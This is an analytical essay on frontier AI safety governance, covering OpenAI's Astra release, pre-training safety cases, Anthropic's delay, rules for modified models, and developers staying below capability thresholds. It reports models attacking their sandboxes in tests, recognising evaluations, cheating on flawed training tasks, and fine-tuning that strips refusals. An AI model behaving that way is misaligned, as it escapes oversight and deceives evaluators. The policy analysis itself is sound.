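On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run, saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. The post also said that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first and began releasing the model on 3 September, according to AFP.

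The post gives some of the evidence behind that judgement. Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would get past Astra's refusals about once in 12 tries, so the argument depends heavily on the classifiers and account monitoring. In tests that tempted the models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56% of the time and Astra never did. The strength of Astra's result depends on how many independent tests there were and whether Astra recognised that it was being tested.

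By the time OpenAI declared that the threshold had been crossed, it had also decided that the safeguards were good enough. No model was officially at Critical without approved safeguards, so OpenAI's framework never required a halt. For 25 days OpenAI worked under rules it devised as it went along, and it restarted its largest run before declaring the crossing. If its policy had treated doubt about whether the threshold had been crossed as a crossing, the halt would have been due on 7 August.

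OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not stopping everything. It used smaller training runs to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment before continuing with the larger run. A complete halt would have prevented much of the work a safety argument would depend on. But the exemption for smaller runs needs limits, because a developer could describe much ordinary training as gathering evidence. One possible limit is a cap on the size of exempt runs.

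### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September ask for safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, whether or not the model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI called a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI developers would find it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The minimum requirement is therefore documentation that might fall short of a safety case. OpenAI did not set a minimum standard for this documentation, but said it was working on a framework to codify the practices.

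The document would have to cover three protections: alignment training, containment and live monitoring. Bu reports that alignment training includes repairing flawed training tasks so that models don't earn high scores by cheating. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise tests, with set levels at which this would block a run. Staff would test containment by having checkpoints from the training run attack their own sandboxes.

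OpenAI also proposed that a training run pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within the time limit. In August, it had relied on staff to stop the activity. An automatic pause is a useful interim measure because it doesn't require anyone to admit that the safety argument has failed. The leader responsible for the run is accountable for the safety case and the response to incidents, and this counts in performance reviews.

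The Indian Express points out that the guidelines don't cover internal use or release. The stage-by-stage safety reviews that OpenAI described in November partly fill this gap. A review had already delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards.

Requiring documentation for every frontier run removes much of the need for an early trigger. The requirement doesn't depend on a test showing that a model has crossed a threshold, and nobody has to estimate how much the model's capabilities grew between tests. The safety margin only has to cover what the model might learn during the run that the document allows. But a long run could still take a model past the capability level its safety case assumed, so the developer would need to specify which results would stop the run and test checkpoints during it.

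### Anthropic's postponement

The postponement Amodei announced on 30 November applies to an earlier step, Anthropic's next pre-training run, which moves from November 2026 to January 2027. HuffPost Greece reports that the company wanted to improve protection of the weights and its alignment standards before training began, and was moving dozens of employees from model development to security, monitoring and safeguards. Amodei said no incident or specific concern had prompted the decision, and that the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

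This is the right gate for the risk of theft, since the weights are created during training. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027* reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, which suggests there was a lot of security work to do.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic disclosed its decision to delay pre-training "for more than a month" in its prospectus of 26 October, two weeks before it declared that it had met its automated research threshold. The delay was therefore voluntary rather than triggered by the threshold, and Anthropic did not owe anyone a safety argument at the end of it.

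Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify the pause, because Anthropic alone set both dates and decides when the work is good enough. It still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A threshold-triggered safety case would have made the end of the pause easier to check, because reviewers could have compared a written claim about security with the evidence, even without seeing the original schedule.

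The postponement also did not hold back models Anthropic had already trained. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches, though it was withholding some newer models from general release until it improved its filters against misuse.

### Whether a halt discourages honesty

An automatic halt may make companies slower to admit that a model has crossed a threshold, a problem GovAI noted in Anthropic's old policy. Stopping can also cause a company to lose ground to its rivals, since leading American companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mint. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of its lead of several months by holding back Claude Mythos from February to June, Tech Trenches reports. He told Bloomberg that even the short delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "painful".

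Commercial pressure can also suppress a warning before it reaches a formal decision. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a *New York Times* report, reports that months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring new models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes security concerns seriously. The episode did not involve a halt, so a milder rule would not have removed this pressure.

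Two cases count against the objection. OpenAI announced its doubt about Astra even though its framework prescribed a halt for Critical models, and Anthropic announced its doubt about Claude Opus 4. However, OpenAI paused only some of its work, and Anthropic could release its model with safeguards that were nearly or completely ready. These cases show that companies will admit doubt when they can keep working, but not what a company would do if the admission stopped all work for an unknown period.

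The objection is therefore strong against an open-ended halt that starts when the developer declares that a model has crossed a threshold, and much weaker against other designs. If every company had to stop under the same conditions, each would lose less by stopping. According to InfoCom, OpenAI makes this argument for common standards and says it paused its own training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

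A fixed waiting period for every frontier model avoids the problem more directly, because nobody has to admit anything. For example, Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, and it wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from all frontier developers. The argument in the example above takes two months to write, so 60 days would be just long enough and 14 days would be too short. Tech Trenches warns that Anthropic's rule exempts safety research and that the company decides what counts as safety research, so an outside evaluator would have to check those decisions.

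Where a policy does rely on a threshold, limited measures should start as soon as the developer can't rule out a crossing, and a halt should follow only if the argument is late. For example, the developer might immediately apply the next tier's security, restrict access to named staff and hold back any larger training run. If reviewers had not accepted its argument within 60 days, all further training and use of the model would stop, apart from small runs needed to finish the argument. Admitting a possible crossing would then be much less disruptive than a halt, and the developer would lose more by delaying than by being honest. The deadline would also fix the time for writing and review in the margin calculation, which otherwise depends on the developer's guess about how long its argument will take.

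## Fine-tuned, modified and derivative models

A safety case covers only one version of a model. The developer keeps training the model, customers adapt it to their own work, and if the weights are public, anyone can alter them. The original safety case may not hold for the derivative models that result. Whether anyone has to write a new safety case depends on how the relevant policy or law defines a significant change.

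### How a change can break the argument

A safety case may depend on what the model can't do, its safeguards, its good behaviour, or who uses it and with what tools, and different changes undermine different parts of the case.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually to adapt a model to one job. It can teach the model a new skill, so that earlier test results no longer apply, and it can weaken the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Careful testers allow for this by fine-tuning the model themselves, and Anthropic allowed for improvements available to "a moderately resourced group" under version 2.2 of its policy. Someone with better data or more skill than such a group could still improve the model more than the testers did.

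Further reinforcement learning can change what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. If flawed training tasks reward cheating, the new version may behave worse than the version the developer assessed for alignment. Any claim that the model would not misuse its abilities then needs new evidence.

Distillation is training a smaller model to imitate the answers of a larger one. The smaller model can acquire much of the larger one's skill with far less computing, which weakens any argument that a model is too small to be dangerous. If an outsider distills a model by collecting answers through the developer's service, the copy runs without the original's classifiers and account monitoring.

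Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them, and takes almost no computation. If one of the original models is good at finding security holes and another at working unsupervised for days, the merged model may be able to do both. The original models' safety cases could all be correct and still not cover the merged model.

New tools and agent software don't change a model's weights, but they undermine the claim that testers had brought out the most the model could do. For example, an experimental scaffold gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 427-fold speed-up on one task. Tools also change the context, because a model with network access can carry out an attack that it could previously only describe. Longer reasoning at run time also weakens the claim that testing showed the model's full ability. If a model failed 300 attempts of ten minutes each, the 1% upper bound on its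 success rate applies only to ten-minute attempts, and the model might do much better with a day.

Publishing the weights removes more of the safety case than any of these changes. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or bans, and can train away its refusals. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic conceded that it might be "difficult or impossible" to pass its own safeguard tests if it released weights or let untrusted users fine-tune a model without moderation. The developer of an open model therefore has to rely mostly on the claim that the model lacks the dangerous capability, even after others modify it.

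### Evidence on cheap modification

There is stronger evidence that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards than that it can add dangerous abilities. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to make the most dangerous version of the model it could. Its researchers trained away nearly all refusals, then trained the model on tasks related to biological threats and on hacking exercises. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High level in both fields.

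This suggests that the base model's knowledge limits what a modifier can add. But the company that wanted to release the model ran the only test, on that one model, and fine-tuning methods have had more than a year to improve since. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, reports that fine-tuning has quickly changed the capabilities of open-weight models without large datasets, though its evidence is anecdotal. There is less doubt about safeguards. Bengio and colleagues concluded in 2026 that people can remove them more easily from open-weight models, and that nobody can recall such a model after release.

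OpenAI's exercise is a good example of the kind of argument an open release needs, because it covered what a capable modifier could do to the model. Tests of the published version alone would not have shown this.

### The one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most exact test for a modified model. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider, the party with legal duties under the AI Act, if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. If the original model has systemic risk, the new provider must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks, according to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream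 Modification of GPAIMs* (2025).

A change to a base model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations has to use more than 10^25 operations to meet the rule's threshold. The table applies the rule to some other changes.

| Change to the base model | Operations added | Share of the original | Does the modifier become a provider under the one-third rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company makes one large change | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes |
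| Three companies each make a change in turn | 1.8 × 10^25 in total | 20% each, 60% together | No, none of them |
| One company makes the same three changes | 1.8 × 10^25 in total | 20% each, 60% together | The Commission has not said |
| A company that can't find out or estimate the original's compute makes one change | 0.6 × 10^25 | 20% | Yes |
| An outsider adds a web browser and agent software | None | 0% | No |

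The three companies in the second row could together turn the model into something very different, yet the rule would not apply to any of them. Measuring each change against the model as the company received it would raise the threshold further, because the base would have grown to 3.6 × 10^25 and then 4.2 × 10^25 operations. The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could still decide that a smaller change was significant, but someone would have to notice the change and show its effect.

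For a single company that makes repeated changes, Orrick advises keeping a running total in case the Commission decides that they add up.

The fourth row follows from a fallback rule for modifiers who don't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it. If the original has systemic risk, their threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Under this rule, all three companies in the second row would become providers. Whether they owed the EU a risk assessment would therefore depend on whether the original developer had disclosed its training compute.

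The fallback also changes with the Act's threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments were urging the Commission to update the 10^25 figure, but that it had not committed to doing so. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, the fallback would become 3.3 × 10^25, more than all the compute used to train the model in the example.

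The Commission chose a relative limit because the same fine-tuning data costs more operations on a larger model. It uses an approximation for the number of operations in training a large language model of the usual kind:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations, as in the example. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens, about as much text as 75 novels, takes 3 × 10^19. This is a millionth of the original compute, and a modifier would need more than 300,000 times as much to reach a third. If a dataset of that size were enough to remove a model's refusals, the rule would not register it.

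Distillation and merging also need little compute, but the Commission treats the two differently when it counts operations towards the 10^25 presumption. Developers add up the compute behind all the weights in a merged model, so merging two models of 8 × 10^24 operations gives one of 1.6 × 10^25, above the threshold. In distillation, the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count, so a company that distils a 3 × 10^25 model into a small one counts only the compute used to train the small model and to generate any private data for it.

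The one-third rule never applies to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that anything the developer does to the model after the main training run, even after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer therefore can't escape its duties by calling each update a new model. No update automatically requires a new safety argument either, but the developer must keep assessing the risks throughout the lifecycle.

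The one-third compute rule is better suited to documentation requirements than to managing catastrophic risk. A company that uses a third of the original compute has probably used a lot of new data, which regulators and copyright holders may want to know about. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and presents this as support for innovation. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission has based its enforcement on them since August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives dates in April and July 2026 for what appear to be the same guidelines, so anyone relying on the one-third figure should check for a revision.

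### Other tests for reopening a safety case

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law does not define "substantially". Out of Control's newsletter article *More on SB 53* adds that the law does not specify whose modification counts.

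A startup might fine-tune an open model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, adding only 10^23 of its own. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that later modifications count towards the 10^26 threshold, so the startup has made a frontier model and has to publish a report if it inherits the original operations, but not if only its own count. The question may have little practical effect, since the civil penalties apply to large frontier developers, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

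The EU's Code of Practice compares models by risk rather than by computing operations. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already fully assessed and found acceptable. To do so, it must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference in abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from measurement error.

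For a model that qualifies, the company doesn't have to give outside evaluators access to it or repeat the full assessment every six months, according to METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the Code. The company may also be exempt from publishing a summary of the Model Report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

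This is the best of the legal tests for derivatives, because it can pick up a distilled model or a new tool that requires no compute. It also stops small gains from accumulating unnoticed, provided the company always compares against a fully assessed model. Its main weakness is the quick benchmarks, which are the tests most likely to miss an ability that takes effort to bring out. The test is also hard to use for someone who modifies another company's model, since they rarely know enough about how that company assessed it.

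Anthropic's version 2.2 triggers also measured growth from the last fully tested model, so four successive 1.5-fold gains in effective compute, about fivefold in total, would have passed the fourfold threshold and led to full testing, even though no single gain would have. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training, so the measure would have missed most later changes. Anthropic had no metric for the effect of better prompting, tools and fine-tuning, so it used elapsed time for those.

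The six-month interval is easy to verify but arbitrary, since a new tool might matter within days. The rule also applied to existing models, so Anthropic might have had to retest a model whose weights had not changed.

OpenAI's approach depends more on judgement. For models subject to the EU's Act, OpenAI promises in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 to update a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". It names further post-training, new uses or integrations, and serious incidents as possible causes. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable one within a month.

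The exception for an imminent release is risky. The new model will have its own report, but customers may keep using the old model with better tools for months. A company that releases a stronger model every few weeks might also qualify for the exception indefinitely, because its next release would always be due within a month.

| Test | What sets it off | Do small changes add up? | Does it cover new tools? |
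|---|---|---|---|
| EU one-third rule | An outsider's change that uses more than a third of the original's compute | Not specified | No |
| EU Code of Practice | A model that is not similarly safe or safer than a reference model | Yes | Yes, if they materially raise the risk |
| California SB 53 | Deployment of a substantially modified frontier model | Not specified | Unclear |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of better fine-tuning and elicitation | Yes | Only through the six-month clock |
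| OpenAI, May 2026 | Reasonable grounds to think the earlier justification no longer holds | Depends on the company's judgement | Yes, if they materially raise the risk |

METR's template gives a fuller list of occasions for quick tests, including every doubling of effective compute, the end of each post-training phase, and whenever the developer gives the model new tools, opens it to new teams or relies on it for significant internal operations. METR offers the template to illustrate compliance, not as a recommendation, but the event-based triggers would be a good addition to Anthropic's approach. The developer would test after any event that could add an ability, compare the results with the last complete safety case, and test again after six months even if nothing seemed to have changed.

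### Who should argue for a derivative

The original developer knows most about how it trained and tested the model, but may not know what others have done to the model since. The modifier knows what it changed, but may be a small firm with no access to the original test results. The host, which runs the model for users, can add filters, watch for misuse and cut off users, but may know little about the original training or the modification.

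For changes below one third, the Commission does not say who is responsible. Orrick interprets this to mean that the original provider remains responsible, unless the modifier puts the model on the market under its own name or trademark. Orrick suggests that providers contractually require customers to report changes, accept audits and pay fines that their changes cause. Contracts can also forbid some kinds of modification.

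Such terms work for customers with accounts, but much less well for strangers who have downloaded the weights. A developer that restricts modification in an open-source licence can also lose the Act's exemptions for open models, although the Commission allows reasonable safety terms. Those exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk, however, so the developer of a model above 10^25 operations has none to lose.

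In the United States, a company that wants to make a major change to another manufacturer's aircraft design needs a supplemental type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration. The company making the change, rather than the original manufacturer, must show that the altered aircraft still meets the safety rules. This works because aircraft are registered, inspectors can ground them, and modifying one is expensive. None of these conditions holds for an AI model on someone's own computer.

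It would be sensible to divide responsibility for safety cases according to who can foresee a change and who can control it. The Commission justifies its rule partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the one-third compute threshold will alter the risk. By the same reasoning, the original developer should be able to foresee the effects of most modifications that use less compute, and its safety case should cover them. A modifier that makes a large change, or trains specifically for a dangerous skill, should write its own argument. The host should argue for the tools and safeguards it supplies. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service and keeps the weights can both foresee and control the changes, so it should argue for its customers' versions as well. The Commission similarly says that control over the weights may help decide who counts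 as the modifier.

### Agreeing permitted changes in advance

A developer could not write a full safety case for every update, and reviewers could not read them all. Medical device regulators have faced the same problem with software. Since December 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. For devices that use AI, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer describe the planned modifications, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but usually needs one for a significant change outside the plan.

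Similarly, European aviation regulators publish a catalogue of standard changes to small aircraft, such as installing certain radios, that owners can have made by the listed method without separate approval. The EU's AI Act takes the same approach to high-risk systems such as medical AI, but not to general-purpose models. A change to a high-risk system does not require a new assessment if the provider set it out in advance and covered it in the first one.

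Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case already contains the beginnings of such a plan, since it allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tools and for some further training. A fuller plan for a closed model might permit fine-tuning through the developer's own service on up to 10 million screened tokens, tools from a tested list, and up to ten times the reasoning time used in the original tests. It would specify which tests to repeat after each change and what result would suspend the permission. The developer would have to test the model at those limits before approval, so that the original argument covered everything the plan allowed.

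The comparison with medicine has limits. A device that reads X-rays has one purpose, so its manufacturer can measure whether an update made it better or worse. A general-purpose model may gain an ability that none of the repeated tests measure, and so become more dangerous while staying within its plan. The FDA also decides whether a plan is too broad, whereas an AI company working under its own policy would approve its own plan and could widen it when it became inconvenient. Permissions for AI should therefore be narrow and expire, perhaps after six months, even if every repeated test has gone well.

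A change plan also binds only the people who agree to it. A developer that has published a model's weights can't suspend a permission or require a repeated test, so its safety case before release has to cover anything that modifiers could cheaply do to the model.

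## Staying below a threshold on purpose

A developer can avoid writing a safety case, or a plan for later changes, by training a smaller model that stays below the threshold, or by testing a model in a way that makes it look weaker than it is. Economists have studied similar behaviour for decades, because many laws apply only to companies that reach a set size.

### How economists detect avoidance

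Suppose a rule imposes a large cost on any company that hires a 50th employee. A company that would have grown to 52 may do better by stopping at 49, while one that would have grown to 200 will accept the cost. As a result, more companies than expected end up just below the threshold and fewer just above it, a pattern economists call bunching.

Researchers measure how many companies stay below a threshold on purpose by comparing the observed distribution of company sizes with the one they would expect without the rule. Company sizes usually follow a power law, in which the number of companies with n employees is proportional to n^−β. If β is 1.8, there should be about 4% more companies with 49 employees than with 50. A much larger difference suggests that companies are responding to a rule that starts at 50. The distribution above the threshold also helps to show the rule's cost. A wide gap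 just above the threshold means that companies give up a lot of growth to avoid the rule. If there are fewer large companies than the power law predicts, the rule probably makes every extra employee more expensive.

### France's 50-employee rules

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, applied this method to French labour law. A French company with 50 employees had to set up a works council to represent staff, with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. It also had to create a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties.

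The main estimates come from the tax records of manufacturers in 2000. There was an excess of companies from about 46 employees, then a sharp drop between 49 and 50. From about 59, the distribution followed a power law again, but at a lower level. Garicano and colleagues calculated that the rules cost companies the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. Reaching 50 employees cost only about a fifth of one worker's wage, but the cost grew with each further employee.

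The estimated loss to the French economy was 3.4% of GDP, mostly through unemployment, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These figures depend on assumptions about how efficiently companies grow, and under other plausible assumptions the equivalent tax ranged from 0.7% to 5.9%.

A later study, *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022), disputes whether companies were really staying small. Employers themselves declared the headcounts in the tax records. When Askenazy and colleagues recalculated each company's size from payroll records, using the same definition of headcount, the spike at 49 disappeared. Among companies with just under 50 real employees, about half declared too few, and from 50 upwards about 70% did. Under-reporting by one employee became suddenly more common at 50 real employees, by two at 51, and so on, which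 in each case gives a declared headcount of 49.

The duties also followed the declared number. The share of companies with a works council rose from about 25% to 60% when the declared size passed 49, but hardly changed when the real size passed 49. Companies that under-reported later grew about as fast as the others.

Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting mattered much, because employers who lie to the authorities risk heavy fines and prison. Askenazy and colleagues reply that a wrong headcount on the tax form carries no tax penalty, whereas payroll errors lead to fines for each missing line. Garicano and colleagues also found unusually productive companies just below 50 employees, which they took as a sign that able managers were keeping their companies small. But under-reporting would produce the same pattern, since dividing a company's output among fewer declared workers makes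 it look more productive.

Garicano and colleagues can fairly reply that their cost estimate depends mainly on the lower number of companies at all sizes above the threshold, and that they obtained similar results from payroll data. The French evidence therefore shows clearly that employers respond to the threshold, but not how much of the response was real.

### Factories that accept a limit

The US Clean Air Act gives plants a formal way to stay below a threshold. A plant is a "major source" if it could emit 10 tons a year of one hazardous pollutant, or 25 tons of several combined. A plant that could reach these limits may accept an enforceable restriction, such as shorter operating hours, to avoid the stricter rules for major sources. Regulators call such a plant a "synthetic minor source."

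The Act counts what a plant could emit under its permit, so a year of low emissions does not exempt it. It also adds up emissions from all the equipment on neighbouring land under common control, so an owner can't avoid the threshold by splitting one plant into three. A plant that stays below the threshold under these rules pollutes less than it otherwise could, which is much of the law's purpose. Avoidance is less of a problem when the threshold is set on the harm itself.

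### A training run that stops at the line

Training compute measures harm only indirectly. A hypothetical developer plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations under a law that requires a full safety case above 10^26. The larger model would be worth $30 million more than one trained with exactly 10^26 operations, but the safety case would cost $50 million, so the developer would be $20 million better off stopping at 10^26.

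If each extra 10^25 operations is worth $15 million, a developer breaks even on crossing the 10^26 threshold at about 1.33 × 10^26 operations. The developer would cap any run planned between those two sizes at 10^26 and go ahead with any larger run. With enough developers, training runs would cluster at 10^26, with a gap above it.

The public gets a slightly weaker model but no safety case. The developer may be able to recover the lost ability without crossing the threshold. If better algorithms triple the efficiency of training each year, as in Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, the developer can wait two months and then use 10^26 operations to train a model as capable as the one it originally planned. It could also spend the money it saved on improvements that the operation count leaves out, such as better tools.

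A developer has more to gain from staying below a threshold if it has never crossed it. Once it has, a smaller training run could, under California's law, spare it the report on the new model but not its other duties. Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, treat the French rules similarly, as a one-off cost when a company first reaches 50 employees plus a continuing payroll tax. Part of a safety case's cost is also one-off, since the company has to hire staff and develop methods.

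### How capability thresholds can be avoided

A developer can try to keep a model below a capability threshold by lowering the dangerous ability itself, for example by leaving detailed virology papers out of the training data. It cannot control the result precisely enough to make the model score exactly one point below the threshold. This approach is like a factory accepting a limit to stay under a regulatory threshold, and a policy should favor it if the ability is really absent and not just harder to bring out.

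The developer can also change the measurement. Its choice of tests matters, because a model that is weak at multiple-choice biology questions may be strong at correcting laboratory protocols. Elicitation effort can matter even more. Suppose a model solves each task in 10% of independent attempts, and the policy sets the threshold at solving half the tasks. The model solves about 10% of the tasks with one attempt at each, well below the threshold, but about 65% with ten attempts at each, which crosses it.

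A developer that would prefer not to cross a threshold can also interpret its wording narrowly, deciding that a model's help to novices is not "significant" or that a cyberattack was not "novel". Each reading may be defensible, so the developer does not have to lie.

A developer's least visible choice is when to test. It can test an early version, before the last round of fine-tuning, or finish its tests just before better tools arrive. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the company's 2024 policy, accepted six months between tests for the time being, but warned that relying on results that old would become uncomfortable as models approached dangerous capabilities. Testing the final model before release would be safer, but the delay encourages companies to rush the tests.

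These choices affect what the developer declares, as in the French tax records, and the declaration determines whether the duty applies. In the earlier calculation, the trigger missed one dangerous model in ten, and 0.38 dangerous models a year got through. If developers used these choices to keep a fifth of the other dangerous models below the threshold, about 0.70 a year would get through.

### Pressure not to declare a crossing

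Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, gives the clearest account of this pressure in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he speaks for himself and not for the company. He writes that when Anthropic was preparing for its higher thresholds, which covered advanced weapons help and dramatic acceleration of AI research, its leadership thought models might well cross them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required protections in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or nearly pausing it.

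Declaring a crossing could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and he thought it would have brought little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He does not think this pressure led the company to make any unreasonable decisions.

Anthropic says that when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway. This is evidence against a strong bias toward judging models to be below the lower thresholds, where the safeguards were practical, but it provides little evidence about the higher thresholds, where they were not.

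An exception for competitive pressure would not necessarily have solved the problem. Anthropic's old policy let it relax its safeguards if a rival was passing the same threshold without equivalent ones. GovAI argues that relying on this clause would have given the company an incentive to claim that its own model added little risk, even when it added a lot.

Consequences can also make companies more willing to say they have crossed a threshold. Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its research threshold, when crossing it no longer required a pause. This fits Karnofsky's account, but the company's models were also much more capable by then. The declaration also appeared in a stock market prospectus, where leaving out a material fact can be costly. Similarly, French employers were more accurate in the payroll records, where errors led to fines, than on the tax form. Declaring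 a crossing may also be good publicity for a company that wants investors to believe its models are powerful.

### Evidence about frontier developers

No one has shown bunching among frontier models, and the usual statistical test could hardly detect it. Suppose developers train 20 large models a year and, without any rule, an average of two would fall just below the line. Chance alone would put four or more there, at least twice the expected number, about 13% of the time. The French study, by comparison, drew on about 200,000 manufacturers.

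Measurement error makes detection even harder. Garicano and colleagues showed that the cluster they found would be almost invisible if recorded headcounts were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and outsiders' estimates can easily be wrong by that much.

A smaller training run is weak evidence by itself that a developer is deliberately staying below a threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, argued in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model. It attributed this to pressure on OpenAI to release quickly and to reinforcement learning being, at the time, a cheaper way to improve a model than a larger pre-training run. The timing also counts against deliberate avoidance, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, five months before California's 10^26 threshold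 took effect. The model was almost certainly above the EU's 10^25 threshold anyway.

There is good evidence that developers face pressure to stay below capability thresholds, but none that this pressure changed a particular decision. The disputed judgements on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex each spared the developer extra duties, but Anthropic and OpenAI might have reached the same conclusions without that incentive.

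The French payroll study suggests a better test. Outside evaluators could repeat the companies' tests on many models, including some far from any threshold. If the companies' scores were too low by about the same amount across all models, the likely cause would be weak elicitation. If they were too low mainly where a correct score would have triggered a duty, that would point to avoidance. This requires measurements the companies don't control, which payroll records provided in the French study.

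### Reducing the incentive and the opportunity

The simplest remedy is to make crossing the threshold cheaper. The table uses the same illustrative developer as before, for whom each extra 10^25 operations is worth $15 million.

| Cost of the duty | Planned runs that stop at 10^26 |
|---|---|
| $50 million as soon as the run passes the line | Up to 1.33 × 10^26 |
| $20 million as soon as the run passes the line | Up to 1.13 × 10^26 |
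| $40 million once, shared over five models, plus $10 million each | Up to 1.12 × 10^26 |
| $50 million, phased in evenly between 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^26 | Up to 1.33 × 10^26 |
| $50 million, phased in evenly between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 | None |

Gradual duties, like the tiers described earlier, work only if they phase in over a range wider than the gap they are meant to remove. Phasing the cost in by 1.2 × 10^26 changes nothing, because each step still costs more than the extra compute is worth.

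Regulators can reduce the burden without weakening the standard by providing templates, reviewing promptly, and accepting one argument for several similar models, as Anthropic suggests in version 3.0. But for a company at a high threshold, most of the burden is the pause, which simpler paperwork barely reduces. Limited interim restrictions with a deadline would reduce the burden more.

Using several measures makes avoidance harder if crossing the threshold on any one of them is enough to trigger a safety case. In its template for smaller developers, METR counts a model as below the thresholds for specific hazards only if it falls short on every listed benchmark. If a developer has a 50% chance of keeping a dangerous model below the threshold on each of five independent tests, its chance of staying below all five is about 3%. More measures also produce more false alarms. If a harmless model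 has a 5% chance of crossing each of the five thresholds, about 23% of harmless models will cross at least one.

Requiring a model to meet several conditions together makes it easier to avoid coverage. Legislators amended California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that did not become law, so that it covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and also cost at least $100 million. The cost condition would have protected small developers as computing became cheaper, but it would also have given large developers a second way to avoid coverage.

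Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose a trigger based on features of the company, such as its total yearly spending on AI research. Their main reason is that model-based thresholds go out of date. Such a trigger would also be harder to avoid, because a developer would have to shrink its whole research budget instead of scaling down one training run.

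Anti-avoidance clauses can stop a developer from splitting or relabelling its work to stay below a threshold. The EU's method of counting compute does this for merged models but not for distilled ones. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, so staying just under it does not guarantee an exemption.

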